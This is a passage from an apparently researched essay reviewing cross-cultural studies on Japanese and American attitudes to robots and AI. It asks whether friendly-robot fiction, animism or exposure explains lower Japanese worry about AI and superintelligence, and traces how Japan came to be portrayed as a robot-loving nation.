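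In the study by MacDorman and colleagues, which did not measure animism, people across the whole sample who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than people who knew something about them, by 1.5 to 0.5. The researchers suspected that the unfamiliar group was thinking of robots from popular culture, while the others were thinking of laboratory equipment. If so, stories do make people feel warmer about robots, but they may do so as much in Indiana as in Osaka.

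*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which a total of 320 Dutch and Japanese participants completed both the scale and a timed test. In the first experiment, the Japanese were less negative only on the questions about emotions, and in the second, only on the questions about dealing with robots in person. The timed tests showed a slight preference for humans over robots in both countries, with no significant difference between the two countries.

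Dutch participants who were more negative on the scale also tended to be more negative on the timed test (correlations between 0.23 and 0.31), but there was no such link among the Japanese participants. Diana and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may have been presenting themselves as they thought they should, or imagining different robots from the ones in the test. Neither explanation is certain, but at least one of the two instruments probably did not measure what it was supposed to among the Japanese participants. Dropout is also a problem, since only 162 of the 389 people recruited in Japan completed the experiment.

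### Robots that look or act human

Castelo and Sarvary suspected that earlier researchers had missed a difference by asking about robots in general. Much like Kaplan, they thought a machine that blurs the boundary with humans bothers Americans more than people in Japan. They ran three online experiments with about 400 people each. Participants saw a picture and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel, and the researchers turned the answers into a comfort score from 0 to 10.

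| Experiment | What participants saw | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jibo, a robot that looks nothing like a person | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri, a robot with a few human features | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine, an android with humanlike skin and hair | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | A photograph of a woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
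| 2 | The same photograph, labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 3 | Pepper, a service robot, described as having no emotional abilities | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| 3 | Pepper, described as able to understand and express emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

The second experiment has the clearest comparison because only the label on the photograph changed. The photograph shows the roboticist who built Nadine, a robot in her own likeness. Calling the woman a robot lowered Americans' comfort by 3.7 points and Japanese participants' by 1.7. In the third experiment, giving Pepper emotions made Americans less comfortable and people in Japan slightly more comfortable.

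This is probably the best evidence that people in Japan respond differently to robots, but it doesn't show that they like robots more. Americans were more comfortable with Jibo and Kuri in the first experiment, and their average comfort was higher with both versions of Pepper. The Japanese participants were clearly more comfortable only with Nadine and the supposedly perfect robot in the second experiment, and Nadine looks much less like Doraemon than Kuri does.

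Part of the pattern may also come from how people use rating scales. In the second experiment, average scores ranged from 5.2 to 7.4 in Japan, compared with 3.3 to 8.4 in the United States. The Japanese participants also rated the human being lower than the Americans did. If they tended to avoid the ends of the scale, every difference between pictures would be smaller in Japan, including the effect of looking human. This cannot explain the third experiment, in which the effect went the other way, but the Japanese result there was of borderline statistical significance. In that experiment, 80% of the Japanese participants were women, compared with 43% of the Americans, though the researchers adjusted for this.

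Castelo and Sarvary asked people whether robots have souls. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 2.9 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. For consciousness, the averages were 3.2 and 1.4. Ikari's team had found almost no difference in general animism between the two countries, so the gap may be larger when the question is specifically about robots. Even so, an average of 2.9 is too low to show that people in Japan generally believe robots have souls.

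Among participants in Japan who had read about the emotional Pepper, those who credited robots with a mind, soul and consciousness were somewhat more comfortable with it (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation was close to zero among their American counterparts. This fits the theory of techno-animism, but the researchers did not test for mediation. They came close in the second experiment, which included nationality and the perception of robots as lifelike in the same statistical model. Both predicted comfort, so seeing robots as lifelike did not account for the whole difference between the countries.

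An experiment by Kamide and Arai (2017), which Castelo and Sarvary also describe, fits badly with the idea that people in Japan welcome humanlike machines. They showed 180 Americans and 180 Japanese people photographs of a robot, telling some that it had developed good human traits, such as friendliness, and others that it had developed bad ones. Overall, the Americans found the robot more comforting, more capable and easier to control. They remained more positive after the researchers adjusted for how readily each person sees human qualities in things.

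Chatbots have no body, so studying them is one way to test whether the difference is only about appearance. Folk and colleagues ran a mediation test, and on that basis attributed the gap between their East Asian and European groups to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, familiarity with chatbots did not fully account for the gap.

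Of these studies, this one gives the most direct support to the idea that people's attitudes to machines depend on how alive the machines seem. But the 675 students in the first study only imagined a conversation. A mediation analysis of survey answers also cannot rule out that people start to see chatbots as more human because they enjoy talking to them.

### Cooperation and guilt

In 2021, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan to play one of two short games for money, either with another person or with an AI. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compares their choices with those of 604 Americans who had played the same games in an earlier study.

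In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then share, which gives both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The human players' points were worth real money. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, and the researchers told participants that its developers were making it sensitive to outcomes in the way people are.

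The table shows how many people cooperated when they were the second player and already knew that the first player had trusted them.

| Second player's partner | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 75% | 66% |
| An AI | 34% | 56% |

Americans were less than half as likely to share with a trusting AI as with a trusting human. In Japan the drop was ten percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Americans again cooperated less with the AI than with humans (36% against 49%), while people in Japan cooperated with both at almost the same rate (42% and 41%). The difference between the countries was statistically significant in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

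Karpus and colleagues also asked people how they felt afterwards. Those in Japan who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the Americans rated theirs at 0.7. In Japan, people felt about as bad after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a human. Ikari and colleagues likewise found that people in Japan object more to mistreating robots, and in a 2021 study, Komatsu and colleagues found them readier than Americans to judge robots morally.

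The researchers did not measure animism or anthropomorphism, so their results cannot show whether people in Japan felt guilty because the AI seemed alive to them. They mention that people in Japan may instead care more about their reputation, even when they play with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who loses out when the machine does. The study also cannot rule out that some people in Japan treat AIs worse than people, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting a drop as small as the one the researchers saw there. The evidence that the drop is smaller than in the United States is much stronger.

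Participants in Japan treated the AI more kindly than Americans did, but they were no more likely to expect it to cooperate. When the AI was the second player, 79% of first players in Japan and 78% in the United States took the risk of trusting it. Across both games, 57% of participants in Japan predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 63% of Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. Feeling guilty about cheating a machine is different from believing that it will behave well, and the two countries differed only on guilt in this experiment.

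### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to if liking robots is different from accepting them as something like a person. People in Japan do not reliably like robots more than people elsewhere do. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 50 studies by Lim and colleagues, who concluded that people in Japan and South Korea see robots less positively than people in Western countries do. Kureha read the international comparisons similarly. The results in which people in Japan are more favourable to robots come mostly from questions about whether a machine has feelings, whether it may look human and whether it is wrong to cheat it. Even on these questions, Kamide and Arai's result and the Australians' liking for Haring's android show the opposite pattern.

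The fourth link in the friendly-robot explanation, that people in Japan like robots more, therefore fails in its usual form. There is reasonable support for a narrower version, that people in Japan distinguish less sharply between humans and machines than Americans do. This is close to what Kaplan originally argued.

None of the samples represents a whole country. In Syrdal's survey 73% of the Japanese respondents were students, MacDorman's participants were academics, and Castelo and Sarvary used people who do small online jobs for money. Students are a particularly poor choice for testing the influence of *Astro Boy*, because anyone who watched the 1960s television series as a child was in their forties or older by the time Bartneck's results came out. Some later samples include adults of that age, but the researchers did not compare people who grew up with friendly robots in fiction with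 people who did not.

The explanation researchers favour most is exposure to robots, but it is not very convincing. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that people in Japan are more critical of robots because they see more of them and know their faults. Diana and colleagues, who found people in Japan less negative, suggested that seeing robots so often makes them seem normal. Exposure does little to explain either result if it can be used to explain both. It is also unclear whether people in Japan see more robots. The Japanese academics in MacDorman's study reported many more experiences with robots than the Americans did, but in Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment the Americans had heard more about robots in the news.

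News coverage may differ in tone as well as quantity. De Boer and colleagues analysed 120 articles about social robots from 2009 to 2018 and found *China Daily* and *The Japan Times* more positive than *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. But both Asian papers are in English, and the Chinese government owns *China Daily*, so they are a poor guide to what most people in Japan read.

The machines have changed too. When Bartneck's respondents filled in their questionnaires, the robot an ordinary person might own was a toy dog. Bartneck and colleagues warned that their results might be only a snapshot if attitudes depend on how many robots people come across. Karpus's Japanese participants played their games in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, with an AI that was little more than a description on a screen. Since Karpus's team collected the American data, millions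 of Americans have had long conversations with chatbots, and they may now feel guiltier about cheating one.

Nationality may also be a crude way to divide people. Castelo and Sarvary stress that many individuals didn't fit the average for their country, and some Americans were more comfortable around very humanlike robots than some people in Japan. Diana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Marchesi and colleagues, who tested how willing people were to include a robot in a ball-tossing game. Whether people held individualist or collectivist values mattered more than their nationality.

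## Whether liking robots lowers worry about superintelligence

The friendly-robot explanation assumes that warm feelings about robots reduce worry about superintelligence, a very different kind of machine. Researchers have hardly tested this assumption. A person can feel guilty about cheating a machine, as people in Japan did in Karpus's experiment, and still expect superintelligence to end in disaster.

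### Robots at home and superintelligence

Much of a companion robot's appeal depends on its body, which is usually small and has a face, whereas a superintelligence might be software in a data centre. A faulty robot dog might do minor damage in one household, but a superintelligence could act in millions of places at once. Probably the most important difference is that an owner can switch off a robot dog, while perhaps nobody could switch off a superintelligence. *Robocalypse?*, a study of attitudes to robot autonomy, describes people's feelings about autonomous robots as mixed. Such robots could relieve people of chores, but in films they often make unpredictable decisions beyond human control.

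Doraemon is the best argument against separating affection for robots too firmly from trust in superintelligence. He is far more capable than anyone in Nobita's family, and none of them could force him to behave, so a child who trusts him is trusting a superior machine. Surveys would have to establish whether the child still feels that way at forty about software with no face.

Adults judge some kinds of AI differently from others. For *Public Perceptions of the AI system to Support Evacuation*, Yoneyama, Fan and colleagues asked 1,000 Tokyo residents about ten AI systems in December 2023. While 49% thought payment by face scan was dangerous, only 14% thought the same of a system that recommends escape routes in a disaster. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey of about 1,200 people, respondents rated their concern on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was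 4.00 for robots that care for the elderly and 4.42 for robots becoming sentient.

These averages don't show that the two concerns are unrelated, because the people who worried least about care robots may also have worried least about sentient ones.

### What a test would need

A full test has to measure three things in each person: which stories they grew up with, how they feel about robots, and how likely they think it is that advanced AI will escape human control. The first is the hardest to measure, but *Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, has a usable method. Its participants reported how often they watched films or series with robots, which of 16 titles they had seen and how well they remembered them. They also rated how positive or negative the main robot characters seemed. A Japanese version could include *Astro Boy*, *Doraemon* and some of the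 darker works.

Researchers would then estimate how strongly exposure predicts liking robots, and how strongly liking robots predicts doom concern among people with the same exposure. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of exposure's influence on concern that passes through liking robots. Researchers would also need to adjust for other differences between people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of 1,099 Americans' support for slowing or banning advanced AI, adjusted for gender, politics, race, income, education and how often people came across AI or news and stories about it.

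Even then, the direction of causation would be uncertain, because people who already like robots may seek out robot stories and remember them better. An experiment would avoid this problem. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants give their views on AI, read a packet of articles and then give their views again. One group's packet is about severe, large-scale risks. Researchers could use the same design but replace the articles with stories about friendly robots, though an hour of reading is a poor substitute for growing up with such stories.

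No study seems to have tested whether liking robots lowers worry about superintelligence in Japan. The closest is probably *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, in which Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) compared France, India, Japan and the United States. They report that respondents were uncertain and knew little about the technology, but leaned towards a negative view of it and mostly supported regulation. However, weaponised AI is very different from a friendly robot like Doraemon, and also from a superintelligence that nobody built as a weapon.

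### What science fiction does to opinions about AI

Research from other countries gives little reason to expect a large effect. In a 2020 survey of Americans by the University of Delaware, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more work on developing AI, compared with 55% of people who never watched it. The researchers noted that AI is often the villain in such films, so the result counts against the view that dark stories make people afraid. The most likely explanation is that people who enjoy technology also enjoy science fiction.

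For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the same team (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the same national sample twice between March and October 2020. Among the 1,017 people in the main analysis, watching science fiction did not predict any change in support for AI. Each step up in viewing frequency was associated with a rise of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For following technology news, the rise was 0.10, which was statistically significant.

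Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched it. The gap almost disappeared among people who ignored such news. But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family were much less supportive (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65). These combinations explained less than one extra percent of the variation in attitudes, and it is hard to think of a simple theory that would have predicted both.

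The most relevant result comes from an open question in which Brewer's team asked 1,936 people what came to mind when they thought about AI. About 3% mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. Science fiction viewers were more likely than others to name a film or a character, but no more likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box, a category that included takeover, surveillance, job losses and general fear. So fiction gave people examples to cite without making them noticeably more worried.

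Experiments have found similar results. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions about banning autonomous weapons, and described the study for Good Authority. Science fiction had no effect on the general public, but it appeared to influence people who watch a lot of it, according to a later article on the same site.

Interviews suggest a subtler influence. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who weren't studying science or engineering. When asked to imagine a terrible future with AI, the students readily described robot wars and dictatorships, and about a third used a film title as shorthand. They found good futures much harder to describe and fell back on general hopes about medicine and safety. They didn't usually treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder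 versions of the same problems might be real.

This could be the basis of a better friendly-robot explanation. If Hungarian students lack stories about good futures with AI, people who grew up with *Doraemon* may already have one, and may find such a future easier to picture. They may not think it more likely, though, since the Hungarian students distinguished what they could imagine from what they expected.

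All of this evidence is limited as a guide to Japan because it is about what adults watch, over months at most, while the friendly-robot explanation is about what children absorb over years. The American studies also took place in a country where many people think first of the Terminator when they think of AI, despite friendly fictional robots such as R2-D2.

### Feeling close to AI in Japan

The closest thing to a Japanese test of whether liking robots lowers worry about superintelligence is a web survey of 1,000 adults aged 20 to 69. Tanibe (2026) ran it in December 2024 and reported it in *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* ("A survey of risk perceptions about the development and use of AI"). Respondents came from a polling company's panel, so they are not a random sample and are probably more comfortable with technology than the Japanese population as a whole. Of these respondents, 46% expected mainly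 good from AI and 16% mainly bad.

Tanibe asked about six risks of AI becoming widespread: unemployment, excessive trust in AI, weaker thinking skills, weaker relationships, damage to human dignity, and unforeseen risks. Unforeseen risks worried people most, and 65.8% expected them. People who expect unforeseen risks may not have human extinction in mind, but the result suggests that the public does not feel sure AI will be friendly.

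The survey also asked how close people felt to AI, using the word *mijika*, which can mean either familiar from daily life or dear. After adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of science and several beliefs about AI, people who felt closer were slightly less likely to expect unforeseen risks. The standardised coefficient was −0.11, meaning that someone one standard deviation above average in closeness scored 0.11 standard deviations lower on this risk. For the other five risks, the coefficients were between −0.02 and −0.06, and none was statistically significant.

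Closeness had a more consistent link with attitudes to data. Tanibe described nine events, such as hackers stealing the data that companies collect to train AI, or developers training it on people's emails, and asked how bad each would be for society. People who felt closer to AI rated all nine as less bad, with coefficients from −0.08 to −0.15. This gives some support to the friendly-robot explanation. Feeling close to AI doesn't change how much harm a data leak does, so people's warmth towards AI seems to have influenced a judgement it shouldn't affect. Tanibe warns that familiarity could lead people to overlook risks in this way.

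But the effects are small, and feeling close to AI may have little to do with affection for it. *What Determines Acceptance of the Generative AI Age?* (Kanoh, 2026) studied 1,528 people in Japan aged 20 to 42 and found that having used generative AI was the strongest correlate of welcoming its spread. People who feel close to AI may simply be the ones who use it at work.

Tanibe's respondents also had a picture of AI that drew little from Tezuka. They thought AI was better than humans at following rules and avoiding mistakes, but they were much less inclined to think it better at adapting to circumstances. Tanibe asked which of three kinds of AI should be developed, and the least favored was a system that judges right and wrong for itself, as Astro Boy does when he gets angry for the sake of justice.

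### A worked example

Some hypothetical numbers help to show how much work the explanation has to do. Suppose that exposure to friendly-robot stories has a correlation of 0.3 with liking robots, and that liking robots has a correlation of −0.3 with product nervousness. Both would be respectable results in this kind of research. If the stories work only through liking robots, the indirect effect is

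0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09.

Someone whose exposure is one standard deviation above the average would then be 0.09 standard deviations less nervous.

In 2026, 31% of people in Japan and 64% in the United States told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous. If nervousness follows a normal curve in each country and people agree with the statement once they pass the same threshold, the average person in Japan is about half a standard deviation below that threshold and the average American is a little over a third of one above it. The gap is about 0.85 standard deviations. For the indirect effect of 0.09 to explain the whole gap, the average person in Japan would have to be about 9.4 standard deviations (0.85 ÷ 0.09) above the average American in exposure to friendly robots.

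No plausible difference is that large. If the gap were two standard deviations, the average person in Japan would have had more exposure than about 98% of Americans. Giving Americans that much exposure would reduce their nervousness from 64% to 57%.

The correlation of 0.3 might, however, be far too low as a measure of what separates Japan from the United States, because an influence that reaches a whole nation barely shows up in differences between its members. If every town in a country adds the same amount of fluoride to its water, a survey of the residents will find no link between fluoride and healthy teeth, however well fluoride works. Similarly, nearly everyone in Japan knows Doraemon, so a study there could find that exposure hardly predicts anything, even if the character had made the entire country fonder of robots.

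The reply defends the first step but not the second. People in Japan don't all like robots equally, whatever made them fond of robots, so researchers can still check whether those who like them more worry less. If a shared influence had made people fonder of robots, it would also have raised the national average for liking them. With a correlation of −0.3 between liking and nervousness, people in Japan would have to like robots nearly three standard deviations more than Americans do to explain the gap in nervousness. Even if that correlation were twice as strong, the difference would have to be 1.4 standard deviations. Most of the comparisons of attitudes to robots found a small difference, no difference, or one in the opposite direction.

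The stories might still reduce people's fears directly, without making them like robots, but that is a different explanation and needs its own evidence.

### Calm countries without Astro Boy

If an entire nation shares the influence, it is natural to compare nations. For each country, the table shows the share of respondents in the 2026 Ipsos survey who said AI products make them nervous, next to what one might have guessed from the country's stories and religion.

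| Country | Nervous | A guess from its stories | A guess from its religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 30% | Nervous: its best-known artificial being is the golem, which runs amok in many versions | Nervous: mostly monotheist |
| Japan | 31% | Calm | Calm |
| Poland | 37% | Nervous: no equivalent of Astro Boy | Nervous: mostly Catholic |
| South Korea | 40% | Calm: Japanese cartoons have long been popular | Unclear: Buddhism, shamanism and many Christians |
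| China | 40% | Calm: *Astro Boy* reached state television in 1980 | Calm: Buddhism, Taoism and folk religion |
| Germany | 41% | Nervous: no equivalent of Astro Boy | Nervous: Christian heritage |
| India | 63% | Fairly calm: *Doraemon* is a favourite with children | Calm: many Hindus bless tools and machines |
| United States | 64% | Unclear: both R2-D2 and the Terminator | Nervous: Christian heritage |

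Israel is the strongest counterexample, because Israelis are as calm as the Japanese and neither Shinto nor Tezuka can be the reason. Poles and Germans are only a little more nervous. Indians are nearly as nervous as Americans, although many Hindus bless their cars and computers at the festival of Ayudha Puja, much as some drivers in Japan take a new car to a shrine. India is a weaker test of *Doraemon*'s influence, because the show reached Indian television only in 2005 and most Indian adults grew up without it. *Astro Boy* reached American television in 1963, the same year as Japanese television, yet Americans are more nervous than the Japanese.

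The three East Asian countries do fit, with all of them at 40% or below. This is more consistent with Okuno's East Asian version of techno-animism than with a theory about Shinto. But Bartneck's Chinese respondents had more negative attitudes to robots than his Japanese or American ones, so even here it isn't clear that fondness for robots is the reason.

It would be easy to defend the explanation by finding a friendly robot for every country where people are calm about AI. Poland, for instance, has the comic robots of Stanisław Lem, its most famous science fiction writer. Eight countries are too few to settle the matter. A fair test would include all 32 countries in the survey and have people rate each country's stories and religious customs before seeing how nervous its people are. Even that test would measure nervousness about AI products rather than worry about catastrophe.

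Even so, the explanation seems more necessary because Japan is usually compared with the United States, which is among the most nervous countries in the table, along with Australia (67%) and New Zealand (65%). The gap shrinks from about 0.85 standard deviations to 0.27 when Japan is compared with Germany, so a writer who started with that comparison might not have thought Japan needed a special theory.

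### Hope for the singularity

The friendly-robot explanation is also supposed to explain hope, and some Japanese optimists, such as Yamakawa and Ito, do credit robot culture or Shinto. However, both were explaining Japan to an international audience, and people can be wrong about where their views come from. Yamakawa also argues that symbiosis with AI could avert catastrophe, which doesn't depend on familiarity with comics.

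People can also look forward to the singularity without having grown up in Japan. The best-known optimist is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* bases his hopes on the exponential growth of computing.

The Japanese public doesn't seem to share the optimists' enthusiasm. Tanibe described artificial general intelligence to respondents as a single system that could do many kinds of intellectual work, and support for developing it was mildly favourable, averaging 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. Support was higher, at 3.70, for AI that can explain its decisions. Tanibe concludes that people want a more transparent version of the AI they already know. Kanoh's respondents, all young enough to have grown up with *Doraemon* on television, were asked how much they welcomed the spread of generative AI, and their answers averaged 5.5 out of 10.

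In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 74% in South Korea said AI products excite them, compared with 47% in Japan. But excitement about products doesn't always come with hope for society. Only 14% of South Koreans expected AI to improve their country's job market, and 55% expected AI to make it worse.

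## How Japan came to be described as a robot-loving nation

The evidence for the friendly-robot explanation is weak, but people keep repeating it, partly because it has been useful. Since the 1980s, ministries, companies, engineers and foreign writers have each had their own reasons for describing Japan as a nation that loves robots, and they have often relied on one another for support.

### The Robot Kingdom

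At first the description was mainly about factories. In 1988 Frederik Schodt, Tezuka's translator, published a book about Japan as the "Robot Kingdom". Šabanović writes in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014) that the name referred both to Japan's lead in industrial robots and to a seemingly unique readiness to accept robots as companions.

Japan did lead the world in industrial robots per manufacturing worker. In a 2010 essay for The American Interest, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson reported that Japan had 295 for every 10,000 workers, while Singapore, in second place, had 169. But most industrial robots are mechanical arms that weld, paint or lift, and companies can buy many of them without anyone growing fond of them. Describing Japan as a robot-loving nation made this investment sound like affection.

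Robertson recalls that in the 1980s, when disputes over car imports led to riots and deadly violence in Detroit, the American media stereotyped Japanese office workers as robots who slaved around the clock for their country. This is an example of techno-orientalism, the Western habit of picturing East Asia as having a strange affinity with machines. The stereotype has since become friendlier, and journalists now write that people in Japan love robots, but they still assume that Japan's dealings with machines need a special explanation.

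### A family tree for robots

By the early 2000s the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry wanted robots to be used outside factories, and planned to make "partner robots" for the public a major industry. More than 22 million people visited the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where about a hundred different robots cleaned, gave directions and looked after children. At the entrance to the robot pavilion, the organisers displayed *karakuri*, clockwork dolls from the Edo period, as the robots' forerunners.

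Šabanović, who visited the Expo, calls this connection an "invented tradition", the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for something recent that people present as ancient. Although the dolls are old, the idea that they are the ancestors of robots is recent. Šabanović draws here on Cosima Wagner, a German scholar of Japan, and the historian Kenji Ito (not Joi Ito, who wrote the Wired essay). The dolls had fallen into relative obscurity until the 1960s, when people revived them to answer the charge that Japan had taken its technology from elsewhere. Kenji Ito also found that popular pictures of robots in 1930s Japan showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. These pictures don't suggest an unbroken tradition of affection for robots, though historians may disagree about how typical they were.

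In 2009 Wagner rejected the three usual explanations for Japan's supposed love of robots, which are animism, clockwork dolls and comics. She gave more weight to the continuing efforts of government, industry and universities to make the public accept robots. People outside Japan also treat advanced technology as if it were human, she argued, so techno-animism cannot set Japan apart. Her argument against the dolls is probably the strongest, because a half-forgotten tradition can hardly have kept people fond of machines. Comics are harder to dismiss, since many engineers say they were inspired by them.

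In *The Making of National Robot History in Japan* (2018), Kovacic describes how companies and the government gave robots a "lineage". Toshiba, for example, has boasted of 140 unbroken years of "*monozukuri* DNA" (*monozukuri* means manufacturing, with a suggestion of craftsmanship). For its 130th anniversary in 2005, the company held an event at the National Science Museum whose story began with a famous 19th-century clock. The clock's maker, Hisashige Tanaka, founded the business that became Toshiba and also built mechanical dolls, so the link is genuine in this case. But it connects one company to its founder, while "DNA" suggests something a whole people inherits.

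Kovacic also quotes an engineer who recalled that the first instruction on joining the industry was "Make Atom!", meaning Astro Boy. A designer of industrial robots at Mitsubishi said they had dreamed of building Astro Boy since high school. These memories suggest that Tezuka influenced some people's choice of career, but they don't show that he made anyone less worried about what robots might do.

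### Culture in the laboratory

In 2005 Šabanović spent four months at AIST, a government research institute in Tsukuba, and interviewed 25 researchers at other Japanese laboratories. She did not ask them about culture, but they generally brought it up. She grants that they may have been performing for a foreigner, because they spoke to her in English and knew she was comparing Japan with the United States. But she found similar ideas in their publications.

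Her best example is Paro, a robotic baby seal that nursing homes use to comfort elderly people. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, presents it as a product of the craft traditions of his home town, Nanto City. Workers there trim each seal's fur by hand in a factory on the site of an old silk plant. Every Paro comes with a birth certificate that names Nanto as its birthplace and imitates a page from the family register, the official record of Japanese households. The certificate leaves out the other places where Shibata developed the robot from 1993, including AIST, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Zurich.

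The engineers who built HRP-2, a humanoid robot, also used tradition for practical purposes. Šabanović watched the robot perform a folk dance, which the engineers said robots could preserve for ever if no human dancers remained. But dancing was also good practice for harder tasks, and the engineers had spent two years building the robot and six years failing to find a commercial use for it. A group of rural hotels offered to buy it as a tourist attraction.

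The same engineers had considered modelling HRP-2 on Astro Boy. They decided against it mainly because his slim, rounded body left too little room for the parts. They also feared that people would complain about putting a boy to work. They instead hired an artist from *Patlabor*, a cartoon in which robots do building work and other municipal jobs.

The researchers may still have been sincere. Šabanović argues that they used culture to justify their designs, make robots acceptable to the public and distinguish their work from that of foreign rivals. In a 2006 plan, government officials similarly aimed to improve public acceptance by linking technology with culture and art. They would have had less reason to do this if they believed that the public already loved robots, although companies also advertise products that are already popular.

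### How two kinds of exceptionalism support each other

Atsuo Takanishi, a well-known roboticist at Waseda University in Tokyo, told Šabanović one of the more unusual stories. He said that the Japanese use the left side of the brain to recognise natural sounds and have many words that imitate them. He connected this with a habit of treating everything in the universe, including robots, as if it had a soul.

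His explanation belongs to *nihonjinron*, a genre of Japanese writing that explains Japan by the supposed uniqueness of its people. Earlier writers in the genre had credited the climate or the psychology of the Japanese family. The theory about brains comes from Tadanobu Tsunoda, whose *The Japanese Brain* appeared in English in 1985. Kovacic lists it among the influences on writing about robots.

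Nihonjinron and techno-orientalism reinforce each other. A foreign journalist who suspects that Japan is strange about robots can find support in nihonjinron by quoting a Japanese expert who agrees, while techno-orientalism gives such experts an audience that keeps asking what makes their country different. For example, the essay *Humanoid robots, culture and history* discusses a 2004 international symposium on the ethics of robots and notes that people abroad often ask why Japan concentrates on humanoids. It attributes the focus on humanoids to the country's "unique national color" and its history and culture.

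When the claim is repeated abroad, it can look like independent evidence. Mind Matters (2019), an American website, said that Shinto leads people in Japan to see robots as more than mere things, but it took this from a research project by AIST, the institute where the HRP-2 team worked, and a Finnish partner. Some earlier versions of the claim also had ties to industry. Umesao presented his theory of migrating gods to industrial designers, Mazda published Yoshida's book, Kaplan worked for Sony, and Joi Ito heard the Shinto argument at a meeting of the Honda Foundation. These ties don't discredit the arguments, but the sources that repeat the claim may not be independent of one another.

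### Robots instead of immigrants

Robertson offers the most political account of who benefits from the image. By one estimate from 1995, Japan would have needed more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its workforce the same size. Its politicians discouraged immigration and looked to robots instead. In February 2007 Shinzo Abe's government introduced Innovation 25, a plan for life in 2025 in which household robots would help care for children and elderly relatives. Robertson says it earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. The government hoped that women with less housework would have more babies. Robertson objects that the government could have made it easier for women to work, for instance by providing more childcare.

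On this account, many older people and conservative politicians prefer robots to foreign workers because foreign workers have a different culture and, if they are East Asian, memories of the war. One of the roboticists Šabanović interviewed similarly said that robots had succeeded in Japan partly because people from other countries make the Japanese "nervous".

Robertson also cites a survey in which elderly people ranked robots behind their own children but ahead of foreigners as preferred carers. This is poor evidence of affection for robots, since someone who mistrusts foreigners could give that answer without liking robots. Robertson is the leading critic of the robot-loving image, but here she relied partly on the journalism that had spread it. She attributes the survey to the economy ministry, but the first source in her footnote is The Economist's 2005 article on humanoids.

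Robertson's most striking example is the family register. Shibe and Tebble, reviewing her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) for the Japan Society, report that Astro Boy, Doraemon and the robotic seal Paro have their own registers or special residency permits. Koreans whose families have lived in Japan for generations do not get these privileges unless they become citizens. The reviewers conclude that the rules give robots more civil rights than some people. This goes too far, because the certificates are honorary and carry no right to vote or claim a pension. They do show how easily officials can welcome newcomers that need nothing from them.

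Robertson argues more broadly that robots reflect the priorities of the governments and companies that pay for them. She told White in an interview that most robots intended for consumers were one-off prototypes, and that promotional videos were heavily edited and sped up. She also said that roboticists' religious beliefs did not seem to affect how they worked together in the laboratory.

### What is wrong with "the Japanese love robots"

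Describing Japan as a robot-loving nation relies on cultural essentialism, and goes wrong in three ways. It implies that people in Japan all think alike about robots, although roboticists, nursing-home residents and Korean families in Osaka have no obvious reason to agree. It treats the past as fixed, although people chose the clockwork dolls as the robots' ancestors only in the 1960s, and passed over the frightening robots of the 1930s. And it contrasts Japan with a single "West". The roboticists Šabanović interviewed said that Western engineers equated intelligence with reason, while they themselves gave robots something like a heart. They did not mention Kismet, an American robot whose behaviour depends on simulated emotions. Americans and Germans also both count as Western, but they differ more from each other in how nervous AI products make them than Germans do from people in Japan.

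The critics make some of the same mistakes. In her 2010 essay, Robertson called Shinto the main cultural reason why people in Japan see robots as benevolent. Shibe and Tebble complain that her later book still generalises about how "the Japanese" perceive the world. In *Emotion in robot cultures* (2010), Šabanović contrasted European automata, which displayed their inner workings, with Japanese dolls, which had neutral faces and left the audience to imagine their feelings. She linked this difference to a Western idea of the self as independent and a Japanese idea of the self as part of a group. She warned that robots from one region don't always follow the same logic, but she still compared Japan with the West.

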